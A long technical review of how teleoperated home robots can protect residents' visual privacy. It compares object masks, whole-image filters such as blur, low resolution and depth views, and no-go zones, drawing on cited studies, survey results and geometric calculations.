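In *Evaluation of Physical Marker Interfaces for Protecting Visual Privacy from Mobile Robots*, Rueben, Bernieri and colleagues (2016) asked people to choose what a robot "janitor" should blur in an office. A point-and-click tool on a monitor was faster and more usable than markers or a pointing wand, although the researchers had expected markers to be easier to learn than an on-screen tool. Markers did help people remember what they had tagged, which would be useful in a home where papers keep moving.

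Raval and colleagues built a system for phone cameras that gives apps only what the user has marked as public and blacks out the rest of the picture. If the software misses a mark, it hides something public, whereas missing a mark that meant "hide this" would expose something private. To mark something as public, the user draws a special double rectangle on a flat surface or selects a three-dimensional object on the phone's screen. In test videos, the software blocked at least 99% of the areas that should have stayed hidden, at 20 frames a second or more.

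In a study with 26 people, half marked a code on a whiteboard and another on a coffee mug before scanning them with an ordinary app. All of them succeeded, and the whiteboard scan took a median of 7.2 seconds, compared with 4.9 seconds for people using an unmodified phone. Marking the mug took 11.2 seconds. At that rate, a resident would need more than nine minutes to mark 50 things in a kitchen, and the operator would still not see an unmarked glass on the floor. The method also exposes anything private that ends up in front of something public, such as a letter dropped on a marked worktop.

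A resident could also mark private regions, such as a desk, on a three-dimensional map of the home. The robot works out its camera's position and direction, calculates which pixels show the desk, and covers them. It doesn't have to recognise anything on the desk, so a pay slip is as well hidden as a laptop. However, the robot needs an accurate estimate of where its camera is and which way it points. An error of 2 degrees in direction shifts the mask over a desk 2 metres away by about 7 centimetres, so the region needs a margin. A bigger weakness is that the region doesn't move with the objects in it, so a pay slip is no longer covered if the resident takes it to the sofa.

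Software could propose regions to mask by searching the map for objects. *Retrieving Objects from 3D Scenes with Box-Guided Open-Vocabulary Instance Segmentation* (2025) reports that programs trained on 3D scans often miss rare kinds of object because there are few scans to learn from. Adding an ordinary image detector helped find some of these objects, including a calendar, which a household might well want hidden. Residents also need to know how the robot has interpreted their instructions. In *Effects of Interfaces on Human-Robot Trust* (2021), people marked an area that a robot had to avoid, and most preferred confirmation in a different form from their instruction. For example, someone who draws on a map might want to see a virtual fence in the room.

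### A written rule with a probability attached

Choi and colleagues tried a list of forbidden objects on a robot that moved around a private home. They wrote the list as a formula:

□(¬laptop ∧ ¬medication ∧ ¬person)

The square means "at every moment", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and", so no frame may show a laptop, medication or a person.

For each frame, a detector gives its confidence, from 0 to 1, that the thing named by each of the three words is present. Detectors tend to be overconfident, so the method uses conformal prediction to convert these scores into minimum probabilities. It runs the detector on labelled images and gives each image an error score of 1 minus the detector's confidence in the correct label. If the detector is 0.9 confident that a new frame contains a laptop, the minimum probability that it is right is the share of labelled images with an error score below 0.9.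 If its confidence is 0.1, the same share is the minimum probability that there is no laptop.

A frame satisfies this rule only if all three things are absent, so the software multiplies the three probabilities of absence. If each is 99%, the frame has about a 97% probability of satisfying the rule. The software then multiplies the video's running guarantee by this probability.

If the guarantee is below the user's threshold, the software blurs or blacks out some of the detected objects, reruns the detector on the altered frame and recalculates the guarantee. It releases the frame once the guarantee is above the threshold. The researchers set the threshold at 0.80, and the guarantee for the complete run in the home was 0.81.

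To keep the guarantee above 0.80 for an hour at 14 frames a second, the guarantee for each frame would have to average about 99.9996%. The method also assumes that the labelled images resemble the robot's video. Even if they do, the guarantee is an average over such scenes, so a household that keeps its tablets in an unusual container could get much weaker protection.

The paper's best-known figure, a success ratio of 0.97, comes from a different test. The ratio is the share of sensitive objects in the video that the software detected or concealed. The only sensitive object in this test was a person. The researchers made 125 artificial videos of 10 to 200 frames by inserting photographs of people at random among unrelated images, then averaged the ratio across the different lengths. The result is therefore close to a recall figure for people in still photographs. It doesn't measure how often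 the method would find medication on a crowded shelf or, because it counts whole objects, whether a blur covered all of a label. In another test, with rules that named different numbers of everyday objects, the average was 0.94.

Longer rules also take more time to apply. The software needs 69 milliseconds on a graphics processor to check a frame for one kind of object, and the time rises in proportion to the number of kinds. Checking for laptops, medication and people would take about 207 milliseconds, or roughly five frames a second. As rules grew longer, the masks also began to cover objects that nobody had asked to hide. Once a rule listed five or more forbidden objects, the detector found fewer of the permitted ones.

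### What viewers can still tell

Covering an object may not keep it secret, even if the software finds every object. Hubers and colleagues tested this in their first study, adding the masks in video-editing software so that detection errors could not affect the results. They recruited 140 people through Mechanical Turk to watch clips of their three office scenes, which showed the electronic valuables, the open doorway and the bookshelf. Each clip had an unaltered version and four masked versions, in which the private things were blacked out, blurred, replaced with colours from their surroundings, or simplified into flatter patches with strong edges. Each viewer saw one version of each clip, picked at random, and could pause and replay it.

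In the bookshelf clip, two titles were hidden, and each one a viewer named counted as a violation. Viewers committed 6.25% of the possible violations with blurring and none with blacking out or replacement, a difference that could be due to chance. Simplifying the covers was not significantly better than leaving them unaltered. The researchers suspected that viewers who identified blurred books had recognised famous cover art. An operator might similarly identify a resident's bank from the colours of a blurred logo.

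The laptops and other valuables were much harder to hide. Blurring them was not significantly better than leaving them visible. Black boxes and replacement both reduced the violations, but viewers still identified a fair number of items because loose cables, a computer case and speakers remained in view. To hide a laptop completely, the software would also have to find and remove its charger. Black boxes also revealed that something was hidden, and one viewer reported "2 laptops on chairs blocked by black squares". Nobody who saw the replacement version mentioned anything missing, though the researchers had not asked.

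For the hallway, black boxes and replacement both worked completely, and no viewer described anything beyond the door. However, replacement covered only a cardboard box, so the stairs and the exit sign were still visible even though no viewer mentioned them.

In *Viewer Experience of Obscuring Scene Elements in Photos to Enhance Privacy*, Hasan, Hassan and colleagues (2018) measured more precisely what viewers could still recognize through each kind of filter. They showed 570 people photographs of 20 kinds of scene. Each person saw all 20 with the same filter, or with no filter, and chose answers from a list. The table gives the percentage who answered correctly.

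| Question | No filter | Opaque mask | Strong blur | Light blur | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the text on the document? | 91 | 0 | 0 | 4 | Not tested |
| What type of document is it? | 97 | 8 | 6 | 25 | 45 |
| What is the text on the monitor? | 94 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not tested |
| Which application is on the monitor? | 88 | 15 | 22 | 34 | 9 |
| What is this object? (A monitor) | 100 | 42 | 68 | 88 | 81 |

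Even a light blur hid text well, but layout and surroundings were harder to hide. A third of viewers could name the application on a lightly blurred screen without being able to read any of the text, and 42% recognised a monitor under an opaque mask. Some of them may have guessed, since they were choosing from a list, but the researchers had tried to avoid photographs in which a keyboard would help viewers identify the monitor. Filters that look similar also differed in how well they hid text. With light pixelation, which replaces the image with small squares, 21% of viewers could read the document, compared with 4% with light blur.

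These results suggest that masks hide the contents of a letter or screen better than they hide that the resident has one. However, the results come from small objects in still photographs. A blur that hides a letter's contents from across the room may be too weak when a camera on the robot's wrist is 20 centimetres away.

### The recognition objection

A selective mask has to recognise an object before it can hide it, so it is most likely to miss the objects that a service needs a human to look at. Butler and colleagues therefore studied filters that need no detector, though they accepted that detectors could supplement them.

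The argument has weakened somewhat since 2015, partly because operators now do different work. Tau's operators make beds and scrub bathtubs. Software can recognise a bathtub, but the robot needs an operator's help to scrub it. When a robot needs help with handling an object, masking software may still be able to recognise that object.

Open-vocabulary detectors search for whatever a phrase describes, whereas older detectors could find only the classes in their training labels. *Vague2Detect* (2026) tested one open-vocabulary detector, YOLO-World, with vague descriptions of household objects in about 1,000 images. Residents would probably give vague instructions too, such as "anything to do with money". On its own, YOLO-World correctly located 29% of the objects. Adding a store of knowledge about household objects and a GPT model for objects missing from the store raised this to 83%.

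That is a large improvement, but about one object in six was still missed. The test objects, such as microwaves and toothbrushes, are also easier to describe than a tax demand. The test accepted a box if its overlap with the correct box was at least half of the total area the two covered, so a mask that accurate could leave part of a page showing.

*Identifying the Unknown* (2026) argues that such detectors are less open than their name suggests, because they learn from too few images. Its system, designed for a robot that works at a table, learns what the empty table looks like and flags anything different before trying to name it. This addresses Butler and colleagues' main objection, since software could cover an object without knowing what it was. However, a family's kitchen counter is rarely empty, and a mask over everything unfamiliar would also hide things the operator needs to see,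 such as dirty cups.

Another way to reduce misses is to search before the operator connects. *Fast and Reliable Open-Vocabulary Object Search with Absence Detection from Robot Memory* (2026) describes a system that quickly retrieves possible matches from images the robot has recorded and checks them before choosing one. The paper reports that the system has high recall and reliably detects when an object is absent. Tseng and colleagues found that detecting absence was one of the main weaknesses. A robot could use such a search to prepare its masks, but would have to repeat it whenever someone moved the post.

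The objection now applies to fewer objects, but some of them are important. A current detector will probably find an open laptop in good light. It is more likely to miss a pay slip half under a fruit bowl, which the operator would recognise at a glance. Recognising an object also doesn't show whether it is private. *Learning Privacy from Visual Entities* (2025) found that the presence of objects did not reliably separate private images from public ones. Software may correctly identify an envelope but not that it comes from a divorce lawyer. A larger model on a remote server might infer that, but the robot would have to send it the unredacted frame.

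### When the task itself is private

Some chores depend on information that a mask would hide. An operator who sorts the post has to know who each letter is for, and one who fetches a resident's blood-pressure tablets has to pick the right box.

A finer mask helps in some of these cases. Murrugarra-LLerena and colleagues' system blacks out only the high-risk text on a document. On Tseng and colleagues' photographs, it kept 26% more of the image content than masking whole objects did, and human judges rated the protection about as highly. With this mask, an operator could tell a gas bill from a bank statement without seeing the account number. But it would not help him sort the post, because he needs to read the name on the envelope, which is high-risk text.

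Alternatively, software in the home can read the text while the operator handles the object. Xu and Ayday (2026), in *Seeing Less Is Not Seeing Safely*, tested a version of this in simulated homes, where a robot had to reach a particular object. When the instruction that left the robot named the object, an attacker who intercepted it could identify the kind of object perfectly, with a score of 1.000. When the instruction gave only a region of the room, the attacker's score fell to 0.077, and the robot still succeeded 99.5% of the time. However, the attacker had only the instruction, while an operator would also see video of the region.

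For the tablets, the robot could read the labels itself, blur them all in the operator's view and outline the right box. The operator would learn that the resident takes medicine but not which one, unless he recognised the packaging. For the post, the software could cover each name with a coloured tag, and the operator would sort the envelopes by colour.

If the software misreads a label and outlines the wrong box, the blur prevents the operator from noticing. Giving a resident the wrong tablets could do far more harm than putting a letter in the wrong pile. The resident could check the label herself, but people with poor eyesight are among those most likely to need the help.

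She could also let the operator see one label for a few seconds. In Butler and colleagues' second survey, 59% of 47 respondents were willing to show operators clearer images in some cases, on conditions such as being asked first or keeping certain objects hidden. Another 19% agreed without conditions, and 16% refused. For medicines, a brief look at the label with the resident's permission is probably safer than a perfect mask, because the operator may notice a wrong box that the software missed.

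## Sending only coarse, outlined or depth images

A robot can avoid having to recognize what is private by degrading everything it sends. A face detector may miss a resident in a few frames as she crosses a room, but a whole-image filter, such as a blur, has no detection step and covers her in every frame. It also covers private items that nobody thought to list, such as a pay slip on a table. But the filter equally degrades the objects the operator needs to see, so the operator has a poorer view even when nothing private is in the room.

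Residents can also check such a filter more easily than they can check a face detector. From one filtered picture of her desk, a resident can judge roughly how the filter would treat the rest of the room from the same distance. Seeing a face detector work in one frame gives her little idea of whether it will work in the next. But the distance changes as the robot moves, which is the main weakness of these filters.

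### What each filter removes

Butler and colleagues designed and compared four image filters: blur, edges and two kinds of superpixels. They also built a view that shows only boxes. Depth images and class-labelled images come mostly from research on robot navigation.

| Filter | What it does | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | Averages each pixel with its neighbours | Small text, fine texture, sharp outlines | Colours and large shapes |
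| Downsampling | Reduces the picture to a small grid, such as 32 by 32 pixels | Anything much smaller than one of the new pixels | Broad areas of colour and the layout of the room |
| Edge drawing | Draws a line wherever brightness changes sharply | Colour and shading | Outlines, including those of large letters |
| Superpixels | Groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour and fills each group with its average | Text and texture | Outlines and colours of objects |
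| Colour-skewed superpixels | Does the same and rotates every hue by 180 degrees | Text, texture and true colours | Outlines and shading |
| Depth image | Records distance instead of colour | Print, photographs, whatever is on a screen | The shape and position of people and furniture |
| Class-labelled image | Gives each area one flat colour for its kind, such as "table" or "floor" | The look of the individual object | Its kind, outline and position |
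| Boxes | Replaces each object with a plain box around it | Shape, colour and texture | Position and rough size |

Blur removes text, but it also smears the outlines an operator needs to place a gripper. Butler and colleagues chose superpixels to keep those outlines. People can still recognise familiar brands by colour in plain superpixels, so the skewed version turns a red packet blue-green. This keeps the shading, so the operator can still judge the packet's three-dimensional shape.

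Butler and colleagues point out that colour and brightness also show how clean a surface is, which matters a great deal to a cleaning service. An edge drawing of a worktop might look much the same before and after the operator wiped off a stain. A depth image would not show the stain at all, or a letter lying flat, since a sheet of paper is about a tenth of a millimetre thick. The operator would not be able to tell that the letter was there and might well wipe over it with a wet cloth.

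Depth data can also limit how far the operator sees. In one of their views, Butler and colleagues blacked out every pixel of the colour picture beyond a certain distance from the sensor. This hides a bank statement on a sideboard beyond that distance without software having to recognise it, but it also hides a person standing there.

Class-labelled images and boxes belong in this section because an error does not expose the original pixels. They are not strictly whole-image filters, since software has to recognise objects or at least separate them. If the software does not recognise a pregnancy test on a shelf, it colours the test as part of the shelf or gives it the wrong label. The operator then has a false picture of the shelf, which is a separate danger. If the software draws boxes and misses an object, the operator sees no box there and may knock the object over.

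### A face and a cup in 32 by 32 pixels

A short calculation shows how much a coarse view depends on distance. At 1 metre, a camera with a 90-degree field of view takes in a strip 2 metres wide. If the picture is 32 pixels wide, each pixel covers 6.25 centimetres, so a face 16 centimetres wide spans about 2.6 pixels. In general,

pixels across the object = N × w / (2 × d × tan(θ/2))

where N is the width of the picture in pixels, w the width of the object, d its distance and θ the field of view. For a 90-degree camera, tan(θ/2) is 1.

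| Object | Distance | 16 by 16 picture | 32 by 32 picture | 384 by 384 picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face, 16 cm wide | 3 m | 0.4 | 0.9 | 10 |
| Face, 16 cm wide | 1 m | 1.3 | 2.6 | 31 |
| Face, 16 cm wide | 0.4 m | 3.2 | 6.4 | 77 |
| Cup, 8 cm wide | 0.5 m | 1.3 | 2.6 | 31 |
| Cup, 8 cm wide | 0.2 m | 3.2 | 6.4 | 77 |

An operator can recover detail by driving the robot closer. Moving from 1 metre to 0.4 metres away from a face puts two and a half times as many pixels across it. A fixed-strength blur has the same weakness. Butler and colleagues used a blur 5 pixels wide, about the smallest that made most of the text in their pictures illegible. If the robot halves its distance from the text, each letter doubles in size in the image while the blur stays the same.

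The cup at half a metre spans as many pixels as the face at 1 metre, since it is half as wide and half as far away. With the cup only 2.6 pixels wide, an operator can see that something is on the table but can barely tell where its handle is. A view coarse enough to hide a face may therefore be too coarse for grasping.

Whether an operator can recognise a face 6.4 pixels wide probably depends on whether he knows the person. *Peepers & Pixels* (King, 2025) tested how accurately people recognise faces as the number of pixels between the pupils falls. They were right 50.7% of the time at 10 pixels and 35.9% at 5 pixels, which is no better than guessing. Pupils are about 6 centimetres apart, so a face 6.4 pixels wide has about 2.4 pixels between them. Familiar faces are much easier to recognise. In earlier experiments, people recognised more than half of a set of familiar faces from pictures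 of 7 by 10 pixels. A 32 by 32 view at close range would probably stop a stranger from recognising a resident, but perhaps not a neighbour who works for the service. King's participants were still fairly confident when they were wrong, at 70.7% for the coarsest faces, so an operator might believe he had recognised someone he had never met.

A service could instead base the resolution on what the operator needs. Suppose, as a guess, that he needs 10 pixels across the cup to place the robot's fingers. With the cup half a metre away, the picture would have to be 125 pixels wide. A face at 0.4 metres would then span 25 pixels, with about 9 between the pupils. That is still around King's limit, but far more than people need to recognise a familiar face.

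Printed text stays unreadable at much closer range. Even from 20 centimetres, each pixel of that picture covers 3.2 millimetres, about the height of a capital letter on a bank statement. A resolution chosen for handling cups could therefore hide most text, though operators could still recognise people they know. A letterhead or large logo would also still be legible.

### What residents accept

In Butler and colleagues' second survey, 47 people saw pictures or short videos of nine things in a home, including a credit card, a pregnancy test, pills, keys and an unmade bed. They rated how much each would worry them if an operator saw it, first unfiltered and then through the blur filter, the edge filter and both superpixel filters.

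Respondents preferred superpixels. For every object, colour-skewed superpixels worried them significantly less than blur or edges did, and only plain superpixels came close. One respondent said superpixels would reveal that the object was a credit card but nothing more, which fairly describes the "can't discern" degree. However, the survey tested each filter at only one strength, so a heavier blur might have been just as popular. The ratings measure how comfortable people felt, which may not match how much an operator could make out.

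Filtering the whole picture at one strength is a problem for the 59% who would show operators clearer images on certain conditions. One man of 22 did not want operators to see a pregnancy test at all, but did not mind how clearly they saw clothes. A single strength would be either too weak for the test or stronger than necessary for the clothes.

The credit card, the trousers and the untidy room also drew significantly more concern when shown in pictures than they had when described in words in the first survey. Butler and colleagues expect people to be even more sensitive about objects in their own homes, and recommend showing people pictures of their own rooms when asking for their preferences.

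A robotics group at the University of Bonn ran two online surveys for *Designing Privacy-Preserving Visual Perception for Robot Navigation Based on User Privacy Preferences*. In the first, 66% of 62 participants would not let a robot scan everything clearly in their private spaces. When shown the same scene as a colour picture, a depth image and a class-labelled image, 77% thought the colour picture could violate their privacy, while 67% considered the depth image privacy-preserving and 52% said the same of the class-labelled image. Participants also preferred a camera that captures only a coarse picture to software that coarsens a sharp one.

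The Bonn group then showed participants a face and an identity card at six resolutions, from 384 by 384 down to 8 by 8 pixels. Participants mostly chose 32 by 32 or less as acceptable, but shifted towards 16 by 16 or less when asked what would ensure privacy. Only 29% chose the most popular acceptable limit, 32 by 32, for one picture and 39% for the other, so a service that adopted it would still leave many people dissatisfied.

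The second survey tested whether these limits change as a robot approaches. Its 149 participants saw frames from a real robot's camera showing a face, a passport, a credit card or a private chat. The robot was more than 3 metres away, then about 1 metre, then 0.3 to 0.45 metres. For each frame, participants chose the highest resolution at which the picture no longer contained private information, and the highest at which any private information was unrecognisable.

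When the robot was more than 3 metres away, the most common answer to both questions was 32 by 32. For the stricter question, whether the picture contained anything private, the most common answer fell to 16 by 16 at about 1 metre and was split between 16 by 16 and 8 by 8 at the closest range. For recognisability, it stayed at 32 by 32 until the robot was very close, then fell to 16 by 16. The odds of choosing a stricter limit were about 10 times as high at the closest range as at the start. A vision-language model showed the same trend, finding no recognisable private information in 80% of the 32 by 32 pictures from the greatest distance but in only 40% of those from the closest.

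People tightened their limits by much less than the geometry would require. A face is 7.5 times as wide in the picture at 0.4 metres as at 3 metres. Halving the resolution from 32 by 32 to 16 by 16 only halves that increase, so the closer face is still almost four times as many pixels wide. Either 32 by 32 is stricter than necessary at 3 metres, or 16 by 16 is too weak at 0.4 metres. The survey cannot show which, because it collected opinions and did not test whether anyone could identify the faces.

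The Bonn group proposes letting users set a policy that lowers the resolution as the robot approaches something private. This is sensible for a robot that only drives past things, but an operator usually moves the robot close to an object to handle it, which is when he needs the most detail. At a resolution of 16 by 16 pixels, a cup half a metre away is little more than 1 pixel wide. The policy also requires the robot to locate private things. Without a detector, it would have to lower the resolution whenever it came close to anything.

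Both surveys reached mostly young adults, with average ages of about 27, as did Butler and colleagues' survey. Older people and people with disabilities, who may have the most use for such a robot, are largely missing from the evidence.

### Robots that find a sofa from 16 by 16 pixels

Software can still extract a lot of information from pictures this coarse. In *Privacy-Preserving Semantic Segmentation from Ultra-Low-Resolution RGB Inputs*, Huang, Pan and colleagues (2025), also from the Bonn group, had a wheeled robot look for a sofa, a chair, a table or a painting using colour pictures of 16 by 16 pixels. One neural network enlarges the picture to 384 by 384 pixels, and a second labels every pixel of the enlarged picture with a class such as "floor" or "sofa". The group trained the two networks together on 9,000 indoor pictures, so the first learned to produce images that help the second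 label pixels, even if those images don't look realistic.

The robot turns on the spot and takes ten pictures. If it finds the target, the robot drives towards it in steps of 20 centimetres until the target fills 40% of the picture. Otherwise, it follows the floor to a new place and looks again. It succeeded in 34 of 40 trials (85%), compared with 37 (92.5%) for a system that used 384 by 384 pixel pictures. With so few trials, the difference could be due to chance.

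To choose the resolution, the group collected 130 pictures of faces, debit cards, passports and private chats, and asked a vision-language model whether each contained readable private information. The model found none in 27% of the pictures at 384 by 384 pixels, 66% at 32 by 32 and 100% at 16 by 16. After the first network enlarged the pictures, the share fell to 49% for those at 32 by 32 and stayed at 100% for those at 16 by 16. But when asked only whether private information was present, the model still answered yes for about half of the 16 by 16 pictures, apparently because it recognised shapes such as the outline of a card.

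*Privacy-Preserving Semantic Segmentation from High-Resolution Depth and Ultra-Low-Resolution RGB* (Huang, Daniel and colleagues, September 2026) combined a sharp depth image of 640 by 480 pixels with a colour picture of only 16 by 12. The table gives the scores for labelling indoor scenes this way, where 100 means the labelled areas match the correct ones perfectly. The second column of scores comes from a collection of pictures that the software had not trained on.

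| Input | Familiar collection | New collection |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp colour and depth | 71.2 | 50.6 |
| Sharp depth and coarse colour | 72.2 | 41.2 |
| Sharp depth only | 68.4 | 37.7 |
| Coarse colour only | 40.6 | 17.7 |

Most of the useful information came from depth, and the coarse colour added a few points. A customer's home is more like the new collection, where the score fell by over 9 points without sharp colour. On a real robot, the system located five of six doors and pieces of furniture, but also proposed two false destinations. Text-reading software recovered 331 of 384 pieces of text from the sharp colour pictures and none from either the depth images or the coarse colour.

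Huang, Pan and Bennewitz (2026) say in *Depth-Only Open-Vocabulary 3D Semantic Segmentation For Privacy-Preserving Robotic Applications* that using depth without colour removes cues that are often critical when software looks for objects by name, so its answers become less reliable. An operator would similarly struggle to tell a tin of tomatoes from a tin of dog food, because they have the same shape. Xu and Ayday note that derived views without colour or text can still carry sensitive visual and geometric information.

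None of this shows that a person could operate a robot from the same pictures. The robots only had to drive up to something as large as a sofa, whereas Tau's operators strip beds and load dishwashers, so they need to see where an object ends. Showing edges was the 16 by 16 system's main weakness, because colours bled across them in its reconstructed pictures.

The software also had training that no operator has, having learned from thousands of pairs of coarse and labelled pictures which blurry shapes tend to be objects such as sofas. A service could show the operator the labelled picture instead of the coarse one, but he would then see the software's interpretation of the home. If it labelled a child lying on a rug as part of the rug, he could not tell from the picture that it was wrong. The labelled picture would also reach him late, because the system that combines depth and coarse colour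 takes 0.37 seconds per picture, which is fewer than three frames a second.

People are good at reading coarse pictures. In *80 million tiny images*, Torralba, Fergus and Freeman asked six people to sort pictures into 15 kinds of scene, including bedrooms, kitchens and offices. With colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, they were right more than 80% of the time, 7% worse than at full resolution. People could also outline and name most of the objects in them. When the researchers cut out the smallest of those objects and showed them alone, nobody could tell what they were, so viewers must have recognised them almost entirely from their surroundings.

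An operator with a 32 by 32 pixel view would know that the robot was in a bedroom, and would probably guess that the blob beside the bed was a lamp. Such guesses fail when something is out of place. For example, the operator could easily mistake a telephone left beside the sink for a sponge.

The nearest human evidence on steering between pieces of furniture comes from research on implants for blind people. In *Real-world indoor mobility with simulated prosthetic vision* (2022), people walked through a simple scene while seeing only a grid of light points. They needed about 26 by 26 points (676 in total) to avoid obstacles roughly 90% as well as with normal vision. That is between the resolution of a 16 by 16 pixel picture and a 32 by 32 one. Earlier studies put the minimum between 60 and 625 points, depending partly on how much practice people had. Remote operators may need more points because,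 unlike people walking, they don't feel the movement.

Better evidence has to come from people who steer a robot through a filtered view. In a trial by Butler and colleagues, a superpixel filter made no significant difference to how many objects people put in a box, though the filtered view was far more detailed than 16 by 16 pixels.

### Where blur failed

The strongest evidence against whole-image filters comes from research on video links for people who work from home. For *Blur Filtration Fails to Preserve Privacy for Home-Based Video Conferencing* (2006), Neustaedter, Greenberg and Boyle filmed actors in five home-office scenes: working at a computer, picking their nose, working without a shirt, kissing a partner, and undressing completely then putting on underwear. Twenty adults with office experience watched each scene at ten levels of blur, from the strongest to none. They wrote down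 what they could see and rated how much it threatened the actor's privacy.

On a scale where level 1 is the blurriest, most viewers could first identify the actor, their clothing and what they were doing between levels 3 and 5. But only levels 1 and 2 removed the threat to privacy in every scene. At level 2, the software replaced each pixel with the average of an area covering about a tenth of the picture. An operator could hardly find the table in such a view, let alone a cup. Only the scene of someone working at a computer had a level of blur that protected privacy and still showed what was happening.

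Neustaedter and colleagues then asked the viewers to imagine themselves in each scene and choose the filter level at which a colleague could see them. The median choice was level 6 for working and level 1 for undressing. Some viewers turned the camera off rather than accept any filter level: 45% did so for undressing (60% of the women and 30% of the men), 35% for the kiss and 5% for working.

The comparison with a robot is imperfect. A colleague checking whether someone is free to talk needs to see what that person is doing, which may be what the person wants to hide. An operator wiping a counter does not need to see what a resident is wearing. A filter that treated people and counters differently could take advantage of this difference, but a whole-image filter cannot. The operator also needs finer detail than the colleague does, so a suitable filter strength is harder to find.

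Neustaedter and colleagues observe that motion helped their viewers identify what they saw in the video. The Bonn participants judged still pictures, so their preferred limit of 16 by 16 may reveal too much in a live feed. Better cameras may also weaken a filter. In an earlier study with lower-quality video, viewers needed pictures two or three levels clearer to see the same things.

Some viewers objected to the camera itself, fearing that if it was pointing at them, it was capturing and sending sharp video, whatever the filter did. Neustaedter and colleagues expect the same distrust of pixelation, edge drawings and even filters that replace an embarrassing scene with a harmless one, although they tested only blur. Blur raised people's average willingness to have a video link at home from 1.9 to 3.3 out of 5. Still, only 9 of the 20 said they would use one, and most of those wanted to choose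 which room the camera was in and what part of the room it could see.

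## Closing off bedrooms and bathrooms

A no-go zone is the nearest equivalent, for a robot that moves from room to room, to choosing where to put a fixed camera. If the camera never captures the bathroom, no detector has to find the person in it, which is an advantage over every filter described so far. But companies use the term for different rules, and most of those rules still allow the camera to capture the room from the hall.

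### Four rules with one name

| Rule | What the robot may do | What the operator can still see |
|---|---|---|
| No entry | It stays out of the room at all times | Whatever an open door shows |
| No operator | It may go in and work by itself, with no operator connected | Whatever an open door shows, during sessions elsewhere in the home |
| No video | It may go in during a session but sends no pictures from inside | The view on the way in, unless the video stops early |
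| No view | It covers the room in every picture, wherever the camera is | Nothing inside the room |

Suppose a resident wants her bedroom floor vacuumed. Under a no-entry rule, the robot can't do it, and under a no-operator rule, it must work alone. Under a no-video rule, the operator could follow the robot's position on a map and stop it if necessary, but couldn't steer by sight, so the rule suits only jobs the robot can mostly do itself. A no-view rule governs what the video shows and can be combined with any of the others.

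Makers of robot vacuums generally close off an area by keeping the robot out of it. Tapo's *How to set blocked areas using No-Go Zones and Virtual Wall* recommends zones for pet bowls, carpet and places where the robot gets stuck. Dyson lets owners exclude a whole room, such as the bathroom, and tells them to check that an excluded area doesn't block the way to somewhere they want cleaned. Excluding a bedroom would therefore also keep the robot out of a bathroom that opens off it.

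Amazon describes "out of bounds" zones for Astro, its wheeled home robot, as spaces where the owner doesn't want the robot to go. Ring, Amazon's security company, offered businesses a service in which remote guards looked through Astro's camera. Ring told customers that guards could see into an out of bounds zone, and beyond the edge of the map, even though Astro could not go there.

Accounts of NEO's no-go zones disagree. According to Ynetnews' *NEO*, the robot may not enter one under remote control, while according to SMARTmania it may not enter one at all. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025) doesn't settle the matter, because it covers the company's website and orders, not the robot's video or excluded rooms. Neither Ynetnews nor SMARTmania says that the operator can't see into the zones.

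Tau also bars entry to bedrooms and bathrooms by default, though only the operator enforces this. Customers can exclude smaller things too, and The Gadgeteer's example is a glass cabinet in the hallway. The operator would still see what is inside the cabinet, as with the letter on the counter.

### From the map to the pixel

Software that enforces any of these rules usually starts from a map. The robot moves through the home, recording where its sensors detect walls and furniture, and the owner draws the off-limits zone on the resulting map. During a session, the robot estimates its position and heading by comparing what its sensors detect with the map. The software then rejects any command, from the operator or the robot's own planning, that would take the robot into the zone.

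The boundary needs a margin because the estimate of the robot's position is never exact and a moving robot can't stop instantly. 1X's *NEO* gives the robot's walking speed as 1.4 metres a second. If the software took a fifth of a second to react, the robot would travel 28 centimetres in that time. Allowing another 10 centimetres for position error would bring the margin to 38 centimetres, not counting braking distance or an outstretched arm. In a hall 90 centimetres wide, that would leave the robot about half a metre to pass the bathroom door. Slowing to 0.3 metres a second near the door would cut the distance travelled before reacting from 28 centimetres to 6.

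A no-view rule also needs a test for every pixel. If the camera is at position C and a pixel's line of sight runs in direction u, the surface it shows, at distance z, is at

P = C + z × u

where u has length 1. If P lies inside the zone, the software covers the pixel. A person standing in the hall in front of an open bedroom door stays visible, because she is nearer than the zone, while the bed behind her disappears. Where the distance is missing or unreliable, the cautious choice is to cover every line of sight that passes through the doorway, which would hide part of the person too.

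Fixed cameras need much less computation because the camera doesn't move, so the owner draws the masks once, whereas a robot has to redraw them for every frame. *Configure Privacy Zones for video devices* describes how owners of cameras from the security company Alarm.com can draw up to three opaque grey shapes over the picture, covering both live and recorded video. Some camera "zones" don't hide anything. Google's Activity Zones select where movement triggers an alert, and the camera still streams its entire view, according to *Set up and use Activity Zones*.

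### What an open door shows

Suppose a robot stands in the hall, 1.5 metres from an open door 0.8 metres wide, facing it squarely. The far wall of the room is 3 metres beyond the door. The lines of sight past the two sides of the door frame spread apart with distance, so the strip of far wall in view is

0.8 × (1.5 + 3) / 1.5 = 2.4 metres wide.

The visible floor is a trapezium 3 metres deep, 0.8 metres wide at the door and 2.4 metres wide at the far wall. Its area is (0.8 + 2.4) / 2 × 3 = 4.8 square metres, just over half of the 9 square metres in a 3-metre by 3-metre room with the door in the middle of its wall.

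| Camera's distance from the door | Width of the opening | Far wall in view | Floor in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 0.8 m | 1.6 m | 3.6 m² (40%) |
| 1.5 m | 0.8 m | 2.4 m | 4.8 m² (53%) |
| 0.9 m | 0.8 m | 3 m (all of it) | 6.3 m² (70%) |
| 1.5 m | 0.2 m (door ajar) | 0.6 m | 1.2 m² (13%) |

Keeping the robot further away doesn't keep the room out of view. At any distance, a camera straight in front of the door captures a strip at least as wide as the door, or 2.4 square metres of floor, though in less detail from further back. The operator can also see more by moving the robot sideways. From 1.5 metres away, shifting the camera 15 centimetres to each side in turn brings both ends of the far wall into view.

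An operator may see into a bedroom or bathroom without trying to. NEO's wide-angle cameras can probably capture the room through an open side door while the robot walks straight down the hall. At full walking speed, the robot would pass the doorway in about 0.6 seconds. The operator would only glimpse the room, but a recording at 30 frames a second would contain 17 images of it.

Wrist cameras can see more of a room because the arm can move them closer to the door. If a robot like Tau's stood 1.5 metres from the door and stretched an arm 60 centimetres towards it, the camera on that wrist would be 0.9 metres away and could see 6.3 square metres of the room's floor. If the hand were wiping the door frame, the camera could see nearly everything. Software that checks only where the robot's feet are would allow both views. To block them, the software has to work out each camera's position from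 the joint angles and test each picture separately.

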